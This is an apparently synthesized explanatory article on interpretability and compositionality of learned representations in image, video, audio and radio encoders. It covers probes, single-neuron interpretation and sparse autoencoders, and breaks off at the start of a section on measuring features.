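# Are representations learned from images, video, audio and radio signals readable and recombinable?

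## What is learned from raw signals, and what it means to read or recombine it

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that studies how neural networks can learn useful descriptions of their input from data. The input may be a photograph, a video clip, a speech recording or the output of a radio antenna, and the description is a list of numbers. Systems that sort photographs, answer questions about video or identify radio transmitters commonly start from such lists. Engineers don't decide what the individual numbers stand for, so researchers try to work that out afterwards. They also want to know whether the description of a familiar thing still works when the thing appears in an unfamiliar combination. Both questions have several meanings, and in practice the answer can depend on which one is meant.

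### How a signal becomes numbers

Sound and radio waves vary smoothly, so a device has to measure them at intervals before a computer can process them. PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on software radio, begins with the example of a microphone, which turns sound into a voltage. A converter records the voltage every T seconds, so sample number n is S(nT). The sampling rate has to be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, because below that rate two different sounds can produce identical samples. At 16,000 samples a second, one second of speech becomes 16,000 numbers, enough for frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. A network can take this waveform directly or take a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Software makes the spectrogram by measuring the strength of each frequency in successive short windows.

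The camera has already sampled an image into a grid of pixels, so the next step is to cut that grid into pieces. Many current encoders use small squares, called patches or tokens. DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, uses squares 14 pixels wide, as *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) describes, so a picture 224 pixels on a side becomes a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. DINOv2 processes each frame of a video as a separate picture. Meta's V-JEPA family of video encoders instead cuts video into blocks that are two frames deep and 16 pixels on a side. In *PriVi* (2025), which applies V-JEPA to footage of wild primates, a clip of 16 frames at 224 × 224 pixels becomes 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens. Each token becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, so the whole clip is represented by about 1.6 million numbers.

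A radio transmitter sends a fast sine wave, the carrier, and encodes a message by changing the wave's strength (amplitude) and timing (phase). The receiver removes the carrier and keeps the changes. At each instant it records a pair of numbers, I for "in phase" and Q for "quadrature", which are the amounts of cosine and sine that add up to the wave. The amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and the phase is the angle whose tangent is Q/I. In PySDR's example, I = 0.7 and Q = −0.4, which gives an amplitude of 0.806 and a phase of −29.7 degrees. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 megahertz records two million pairs a second. Neither number means much by itself, because a small shift in timing changes both even if the amplitude stays the same.

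Engineers have not settled on one way to prepare these pairs for a network. In *Radio-FM*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) scale each recording by its average power and split the I and Q values into separate patches, leaving later layers to relate the two. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) describes a mix of 32 tokens from the waveform and 8 from its frequency spectrum.

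### Encoders, embeddings and training

The encoder is the network that turns these pieces into a representation. The MIT course-notes chapter *Representation Learning* defines a representation as a function g from the raw data, a list of d numbers, to a new list of k numbers that makes later tasks easier. Often k is smaller than d, though in many modern systems it is larger. The output for a particular input, or for one patch of it, is an embedding. After training, the network's weights stay fixed while the embedding varies with the input.

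A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons and a patch has the embedding (2, 0, 1). The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives that patch a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A direction can represent something that none of its neurons represents alone. Each layer has its own embeddings. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about what a direction represents is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept definition and test dataset.

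The information in an embedding depends heavily on the training objective. In the oldest objective, label prediction, people assign a category to each example and the network learns to output it. In contrastive training, the network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one example and different embeddings to different examples. *IQFM A Wireless Foundational Model for I/Q Streams in AI-Native 6G* (2025) applies contrastive training to raw radio samples. Text matching applies the same principle to pairs made of a picture and its caption, and OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example.

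Masked training hides part of the signal and has the network fill it in. The MIT notes cite an image model that learned with 75% of its patches hidden. Zhou and colleagues hide patches at the same rate in radio, choosing them separately for I and Q so that one channel can help restore the other. A newer variant predicts the embedding of the missing part rather than the part itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video encoder this way in *V-JEPA 2*, using more than a million hours of video and a slowly updated copy of the encoder to supply the target embeddings. They argue that a network predicting pixels must model unpredictable detail, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, while one predicting embeddings can ignore it.

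Of these objectives, only labels and captions bring human words into training. The others give the network no names for anything, and the signals have no vocabulary of their own. A language model's input is already made of symbols that people invented to carry meaning, so a researcher can start to work out what a feature does by reading the words that activate it. *RIS-MAE* (2025) describes I/Q signals, by contrast, as continuous time series in which neighbouring samples depend strongly on one another. In images, patch boundaries follow a grid regardless of content and may split a wheel into four. A 14-pixel square or a few microseconds of radio has no set meaning, so any name for a feature has to come from outside, through labelled data, captions or human judges, and may fit poorly.

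### Three meanings of "readable"

Researchers call a representation readable, or interpretable, based on any of three different kinds of result. A simple classifier may recover a concept from the embeddings. A person who has studied a feature may correctly predict which new inputs will activate it. Or changing the feature inside the running network, which is called steering, may change the output as expected from the interpretation.

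Some theory links decoding to steering. Lee and colleagues report work on language models showing that, with a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors, the direction that detects a concept and the direction that changes it can be treated as the same. The proof covers only the last layer, just before the model scores every word in its vocabulary. An encoder such as V-JEPA 2 has no such layer, so for raw signals the link has to be tested case by case.

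Decoding is the cheapest of the three to check, and the usual tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced under that name. The procedure is short:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in the measurement can alter it.
2. Run labelled examples through it and save the embedding h of each at one chosen layer.
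3. Fit a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), that predicts the label from h. Only W and b are learned; softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples that played no part in the fitting.

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. When they probed ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the error in naming the object was 99% at the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The later layers make information about the object easier to use, but they cannot hold more of it than the pixels do, since everything in them is computed from the pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains the same information, but a person could not read it quickly enough to escape the lion. A linear probe measures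 how close a concept is to the easily usable form. The probe is kept simple because a powerful enough classifier could do the network's remaining work itself, and its accuracy would then be wrongly credited to the network.

The result also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. So a failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

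A successful probe shows that information is present in the embedding, but the network may never use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this with text in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A small classifier (with one hidden layer, so not strictly linear) still recovered tense from one network's sentence embeddings with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. When training started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for that type of network fell to about 60%.

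*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for images. It examines questions about colour, material and shape that two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered wrongly. These models join an image encoder to a language model, so a probe can project the image tokens onto the language model's vocabulary and check whether the right word outranks its rivals. By this estimate, the models had encoded the needed evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe can be wrong, the paper also gives lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the object is blurred or hidden. Directing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not, which makes the account more believable.

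Showing that a network uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, describes two ways to do this. The first removes from each embedding h its component along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and measures how much the network's performance drops. The second copies that component from one input's embedding into another's and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If an intervention has no effect, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. The survey recommends probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test with such interventions. That seems right, and it means that a good deal of published probing shows only that information is present, though readers may take it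 to show that the network uses it.

### Three meanings of "recombinable"

The general idea behind recombination is compositionality. The usual definition, which comes from the study of language, is that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, explain that compositionality is attractive because a network with separate, reusable descriptions of animals and backgrounds could represent a cow on a beach after training on cows and beaches only separately. They also find four faults in the usual definition. It assumes a symbolic expression, which an embedding is not. It doesn't specify what "structure" means. It allows any rule for combining parts, including the arbitrary one by which "kick the bucket" means to die. Finally, it treats compositionality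 as all or nothing, when degrees would make more sense.

Their replacement uses K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Let Z be a set of embeddings and W the strings of discrete symbols that best compress it. Compositionality is then the ratio K(Z)/K(Z|W), the length of the shortest program that produces the embeddings from scratch divided by the length of the shortest one that produces them given the symbols. The ratio is high when the embeddings are complex but a simple rule builds them from parts. Nobody can compute it exactly, but compression methods give estimates. It is also a slightly awkward measure for raw signals, because continuous detail that the symbols don't capture, such as the exact position of an object or the exact pitch of a voice, adds to both lengths and pulls the ratio towards 1.

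Most experiments use narrower tests, such as whether the embeddings of two separate pictures sum to the embedding of a picture containing both subjects. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found that this roughly holds for an elephant and a pink ball, whereas adding the pixels produces a blurred double image. Over ten such examples, the effect was clear in the embeddings of a vision transformer (p < 10⁻⁵) and absent in pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample. There is now a formal theory of when such addition should hold.

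Another test is whether a readout works on combinations it was not fitted to. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) runs this test on linear probes that predict where a point lies on a chart. The training charts covered every horizontal and every vertical position but left out 16 pairings of the two, which were kept for the test. The remaining test combines parts of two embeddings, uses a generator to turn the result back into a picture or a sound, and checks whether the intended scene comes out.

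### Passing one test and failing another

Four pictures and two imaginary encoders can show how these tests give different results. Each picture contains a disc or a square, in red or blue. Encoder P has three neurons and encoder Q has two.

| Picture | Embedding from P | Embedding from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Red disc | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Red square | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Blue disc | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 2) |
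| Blue square | (−1, −1, 1) | (−2, 0) |

P looks very readable. Its first neuron is 1 for discs and −1 for squares, so a person can predict it perfectly, and a probe fitted to all four pictures can recover shape without error. But P's embeddings are not sums of a shape vector and a colour vector. If they were, red disc plus blue square would equal red square plus blue disc, whereas the sums are actually (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). The third neuron, which responds to the pairing of shape and colour, causes the mismatch. It can also make a probe fail on a picture it was not fitted to. If the blue square is left out, the widest-margin linear classifier for the other three pictures has weights (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) and offset 1/3. It classifies those three correctly but gives the blue square a score of +1/3, which labels it a disc. If the layers after P ignore the first neuron, steering that neuron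 has no effect on the output.

In Q the sums match exactly, and half the total of the two neurons' values gives the shape of every picture, but neither neuron alone represents shape or colour. Q would therefore seem unreadable to a researcher who inspected one neuron at a time, but close to ideal to one who looked for directions.

Disagreements of this kind divide the research into four views of where meaning sits:

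- Single neurons carry it, or enough of them do that a person can learn what a network represents by studying them one by one.
- Directions carry it, many more of them than there are neurons and only a few active at once, so that a tool such as a sparse autoencoder has to pull them apart.
- Regions and curves carry at least some of it, in the way that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no list of separate directions describes such shapes well.
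- Readable parts appear reliably only where the training objective or the design of the network puts them there.

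## The view that single neurons can be read

If single neurons carry meaning, interpreting a network is slow but simple. A researcher picks a neuron, finds out what makes it respond, records the answer and moves on to the next. One argument for this view is that neurons are units of the network's own calculation, while researchers usually choose or fit directions afterwards. Most networks apply their nonlinear step to each neuron separately. The ReLU, a common choice, replaces a neuron's negative values with zero and leaves its positive values unchanged.

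### Early evidence from image networks

Neurons were the first units researchers used to interpret deep networks, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The simplest method is to run many pictures through the network and collect those that activate a neuron most strongly. These top-activating examples are real photographs, so they are easy to look at, but each one contains many things. If a neuron's top twenty pictures all show dogs on grass, the neuron may be responding to the dogs, the grass or the colour green.

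Feature visualization tries to remove that ambiguity by generating a picture that activates the neuron. It starts from random noise x and gradually changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation a(x). Each step is x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size. Without further constraints, this tends to produce static that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble anything. Practitioners therefore penalise noisy pictures, and they shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly between steps so that it can't depend on one exact alignment of pixels. The idea dates from 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised it in 2017 with a set of striking images.

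Both methods leave the naming to a person, but in *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated it. They assembled pictures labelled with more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the areas where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values, then compared those areas with the areas labelled as each concept. The score was the area the two shared divided by the area covered by either, with both totalled over the dataset. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded the low threshold of 0.04.

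A control in the same study is better evidence for the single-neuron view. Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons with random rotations, which are mixtures of the neurons that contain exactly the same information, and found far fewer distinct concepts. The imaginary encoder Q mixes signals in this way, since its two neurons are the sum and the difference of a shape signal and a colour signal. Unlike Q's neurons, those in real image networks lined up with nameable concepts more often than arbitrary axes would.

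Matching a neuron to a label doesn't explain how the neuron comes to respond to that concept. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for that explanation in the weights of InceptionV1, a photograph classifier from 2014. They found groups of connected neurons, which they called circuits, that worked like small readable programs. Curve detectors fed a circle detector, and detectors for wheels and windows fed a car detector. Some circuits performed logical operations such as AND and XOR on visual features.

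In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, a network that learns from pictures and captions. One of its neurons responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These images are not similar in shape or colour, so the neuron seemed to represent an idea.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The same research programme produced the best-known evidence against reading neurons one by one. Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The problem was worse in deeper layers, and hardly any neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

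*Zoom In* also described a circuit that suggested a cause. A clear car detector in one layer appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog detectors in the next. Olah and colleagues thought the network was short of neurons and saved them by storing "car" as a pattern across the dog detectors, a pattern that later layers could read back. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so the two would seldom interfere. This idea became the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

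If a network packs several features into each neuron, the particular set that one neuron responds to is nearly arbitrary, since many other arrangements would work equally well. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a small language model, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Much of the field then moved to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks meant to undo the packing.

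### The reinterpretation

Nick Cammarata found the car-to-dog circuit with Chris Olah in 2019. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, he now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that both famous examples were misinterpreted.

On the new account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards, rather than cats or cars. This description comes from DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay. Cat faces and car fronts both activate the neuron because they contain the V, as do fox faces and some flames and jets of water. Soft, round shapes lower its activation.

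The car-to-dog circuit has a similar explanation. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports that Cammarata's team traced the signals through the circuit and cut individual connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, which can be a dog or a car. The signal then goes to both the parts of the network that classify cars and the parts that classify dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron decodes a hidden "car" signal from the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

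The team attributes the earlier dog interpretations to feature visualization. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, which contains a great many photographs of dogs, so a procedure that searches for the highest activation can easily add fur and snouts to the picture, even if the neuron mainly responds to a pose. The team changed the settings so that the synthetic picture had to activate the network along the same path as real photographs do. They also looked at what pushes each neuron's value lowest, as a second clue to its function. In the V-shape case, round objects produce the lowest values, which makes "cat" an unlikely description.

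This part of the argument is persuasive, and a sceptic could check it with a picture of a cat curled up asleep, which has a round outline. The picture should activate the neuron if it detects cats and cars, but not if it detects a V shape.

### A cleaner network of the same size

Nearly the whole last layer of InceptionV1 had looked unreadable. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made the result look worse. The test was to train a network with newer design features but the same model size and training data. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons in the improved network are easily interpretable.

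DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture instead of cutting it into patches and comparing them with one another. One of the changes is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. This lets information go around the layer unchanged, so the layer doesn't have to pass on everything that later layers will need in addition to doing its own work.

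The comparison counts against the simplest explanation of superposition, which is that a network mixes concepts because it has too few neurons. If that were the cause, a network of the same size trained on the same photographs should have mixed its concepts too. However, residual connections reduce how much each layer must represent, so the older network's layers may have been short of neurons even if the newer network's layers were not. In that case, the explanation would still predict superposition in the older network.

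Two further experiments address that answer. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons responded to specific kinds in the large ones. In the second experiment, described by 高, the team cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, which has no residual path around it, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition would predict ten neurons that each mixed unrelated features, but the team found broad ones, such as a neuron for curves and rings that replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

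The second experiment is limited evidence because it concerns layer 3b, an early layer where the features are mostly simple shapes, and curves at different angles merge naturally into "curves". It is less clear what a merged neuron for telephones and spaniels would look like. The 300-fold range of sizes is stronger evidence because it covers entire networks, including late layers.

Other work on InceptionV1 supports the opposite view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found interpretable features that were not apparent in single neurons, including curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific parts. Cammarata's team, however, reported that such features responded to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons did. Both findings can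 be true, since a decomposition can find some useful features and many vague ones, but they support opposite advice about whether to start with single neurons or with sparse autoencoder features.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to odd collections of things. Cammarata explains most of them by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and, during training, adds others related to those it already has. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives a visual illustration in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, round things, a dog in a flower field and eventually broccoli.

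The claim is that each step in this neuron's development had a reason, which a researcher can recover by watching training or following the connections, even though the neuron looks like a jumble to anyone who sees only the flowers and the broccoli. Under superposition, there would be no such path. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, including its messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons available. They too were coming to respond to features similar to those they already detected.

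So "clean" means something weaker here than "one neuron, one concept". A person who knows only that the rapeseed neuron is active can't tell whether the picture contains a flower or broccoli without checking other neurons. This limits how readable the neuron is, even if its history makes perfect sense.

Almost any two things have something in common, so it is also easy to invent a shared feature that seems to explain a neuron's responses. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) gives the example of an image neuron that responds to mazes and to hairy dogs, and separates it into two "virtual" neurons, one for each. A believer in recursive generalization could reply that the neuron responds to winding parallel lines, which mazes and shaggy coats both contain. That description may be correct, or it may only fit the pictures it was based on. It can be tested on pictures that weren't used to write it, such as ploughed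 fields and corduroy.

### What the language-model results add

Cammarata and Goodfire have tested neuron descriptions on new inputs most thoroughly in language models. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two "poles" that can have different meanings. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used different models, tools and criteria.

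The prediction tests are more informative than the audit. DeepTech深科技 describes a trial with 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which AI agents used written descriptions to write new texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that should not. Where the team could evaluate the description, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. Tigges and colleagues, who published the companion paper in November 2026, report that a model given only the description could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easier test than telling them from similar texts. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

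Another defence of this view is based on what a neuron does rather than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the concepts that each neuron adds to a language model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

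Critics have mostly accepted these measurements but questioned how much follows from them. One issue is the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's expert neurons (those in the sub-networks it selects for each piece of text), and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. With so many neurons involved, short descriptions of each one do not combine into a short description of what the network did with an input.

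The choice of test data also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations should be judged by how well they hold in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing them on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. Equivalent tests for image networks would use X-rays, line drawings or familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. A V-shape description that holds for ordinary photographs could fail on all of these.

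### Beyond classifiers and language models

Cammarata presents the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis, and its image results cover only convolutional networks that learn to classify photographs. The labels may matter a great deal, because the last layer of such a network feeds directly into a list of categories that people wrote, so training rewards neurons that help to separate those categories. DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 learn without labels, so their training has no such reward. The CLIP neurons show that single neurons can have meanings without a fixed list of categories, though CLIP did learn from captions.

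Even if every neuron in a patch-based encoder can be read, the numbers in the encoder's output may not be readable. Most of these encoders are transformers, as language models are. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and the neurons in these studies sit inside the blocks that read from and write to that total. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata's view may hold for neurons but not for the embedding that most users of an encoder receive. In DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2, that embedding comes from the residual stream.

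A critic would first ask for blind ratings, in which judges who don't know which network a neuron came from read its description and predict its response to new pictures. They would do the same for random directions and for neurons in an untrained network. The untrained network is an essential control because, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Researchers have run controlled studies of human understanding on older image networks, some of them patch-based. For the new claims, inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure, which concerns language models.

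The critic would then ask for the same tests on encoders for video, sound and radio. Speech researchers have examined single neurons in acoustic models, and people can listen to the clips that activate a neuron most. Neurons in radio encoders are harder to interpret this way, because their top-activating examples are short runs of I and Q values and feature visualization would produce another waveform that few people could recognise.

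## The view that concepts are sparse directions

Many researchers think that an algorithm can separate the concepts in an encoder's embeddings even if they overlap. In their view, each embedding is roughly a sum of a few directions, one for each concept, and interpreting an encoder means finding the directions it uses.

The method comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. They did not build edges into the procedure, but most of the patterns it produced were short edges at a particular place and angle, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Current work applies the same method to embeddings instead of pixels.

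### The hypothesis in symbols

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an embedding e of p numbers is approximately a weighted sum:

e ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dₖ is a direction of length 1 that corresponds to one concept, zₖ is the strength of that concept in the input, and b is a fixed offset, usually close to the average embedding. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, spell out three conditions that usually come with it:

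- There are many more directions than dimensions (m is much larger than p).
- The directions are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of any two is at most some small number δ in absolute value.
- Only a few strengths, at most K of them, are nonzero for any one embedding.

This is called superposition because there are more directions than dimensions. A space of p dimensions has room for only p directions at exact right angles, but far more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, so a measurement of one concept picks up only about 3% of the strength of another. With 20 other concepts active at full strength, the random errors add up to roughly √20 × 0.03 ≈ 0.14, and the concept is still easy to detect. With 500 active, the errors reach 0.7, which is nearly enough to hide it. Superposition therefore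 works only if most concepts are absent from most inputs, which seems true of photographs.

*Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a web essay that examines one image encoder, demonstrates the effect with a small network that compresses each picture of a handwritten digit into two numbers before classifying it. By the end of training, the ten digits lie along ten separate directions around the origin.

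Klindt and colleagues combine two bodies of theory to argue that superposition can be undone. The first proves that, under certain assumptions, a network that learns to recognise objects produces embeddings that are weighted sums of a scene's underlying variables. The second, compressed sensing, shows that one can recover the variables from the sums alone, even when there are more variables than sums, as long as few variables are nonzero at once. One of the assumptions is that scenes with different variables never produce the same embedding, which is hard to check for real photographs.

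Chiaburu and colleagues stress that a dictionary of directions can meet all three conditions without matching any human concept, so they regard the conditions as at most necessary, not sufficient.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns the directions from examples. It has an encoder and a decoder of its own, usually of one layer each. The encoder computes

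z = σ(W_enc(e − b) + c)

where each row of W_enc acts as a detector for one feature, c shifts each detector's threshold, and σ is a nonlinear step such as the ReLU. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding as ê = b + W_dec z. The columns of W_dec are the directions d₁ to dₘ, and together they form the dictionary.

Training leaves the image encoder untouched and adjusts only the SAE, over millions of embeddings, to minimise

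‖e − ê‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with each feature's activation, so training drives a feature to zero wherever it adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. Researchers fix the length of the directions because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty just by making z smaller and the directions longer.

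Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has to represent three concepts: wheel with direction (1, 0), fur with direction (−0.6, 0.8), and water with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Let b and c be zero, and let the encoder use the same three directions as detectors.

| Patch contains | Embedding e | Scores for wheel, fur, water | z after ReLU | Reconstruction ê |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur at strength 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) | −1.2, 2, −0.56 | (0, 2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) |
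| Wheel and fur, each at strength 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4, 0.4, −0.88 | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.16, 0.32) |

The SAE reconstructs the patch with only fur exactly. To edit it, a researcher sets fur to 0 and wheel to 2 and decodes again, which gives (2, 0), the exact embedding of a patch with a wheel at strength 2. For the patch with both concepts, the SAE activates the right two features, but each at only 40% of its true strength, because the two directions partly cancel. This interference is much smaller when there are far more dimensions and the directions are nearly orthogonal.

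The L1 penalty makes every feature strength come out slightly too low. For example, if a feature should have strength 2, the loss (2 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. A top-k SAE avoids this by training on reconstruction alone, keeping the k largest scores and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK, a variant, applies the limit to a whole batch, so an image of a crowded street can use more features than a patch of sky. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs train the first few features to give a rough reconstruction by themselves and larger groups to give finer ones.

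A larger k makes the code less sparse but lets the SAE explain more of the variance in the embeddings. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The SAE explained 31.3% of the variance with one active feature per picture, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. The quarter left unexplained with 50 features may be noise, or it may contain concepts that the dictionary lacks.

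### What the dictionaries contain

A vision transformer produces an embedding for each patch of a picture and one for the whole picture, and either kind can be decomposed. The whole-picture embedding usually comes from a class token, an extra token processed along with the patches. Chiaburu and colleagues note that most image SAEs are trained on whole-picture embeddings. Patch-level dictionaries have the advantage of showing where in the picture a feature is active.

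*Playing with Vision Embeddings* uses whole-picture embeddings from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Its SAE expands each 384-number embedding into 12,288 features and keeps at most 32 active per picture. A photograph of a path through redwoods breaks down into features for trees, greenery, fences and paths. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest feature seems to represent that one bridge.

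Two features in this dictionary both looked like "strawberry", so the essay's author varied the pictures one property at a time. As the strawberry got smaller, feature 1511 weakened and feature 2314 strengthened, until the strawberry was tiny. Adding more strawberries of the same size also weakened 1511 and strengthened 2314. For a single large strawberry, feature 1511 had a value of 0.511 when the strawberry was whole and 0.067 when it was sliced. So 1511 seems to need one large, whole strawberry, while 2314 responds to many small ones, whole or sliced. It took several experiments to separate these two features out of twelve thousand, and anyone labelling them from a glance at the pictures could easily have called both "strawberry".

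*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) contains the broadest survey of patch-level features. Annotators described about 6,600 of them, from every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled photographs. Early layers mostly had features for colours and lines, while later layers had features for whole objects and object parts, such as the foreheads of many different animals. Some features depend on the patch grid. One in the first layer detects L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a single patch.

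The training objective also seems to matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained patch-level SAEs with 24,576 features on CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature for Brazil responded most strongly to lamps. They conclude that a network learns cultural knowledge from captions that it does not learn from pictures alone.

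### Measuring the features and repeating the result

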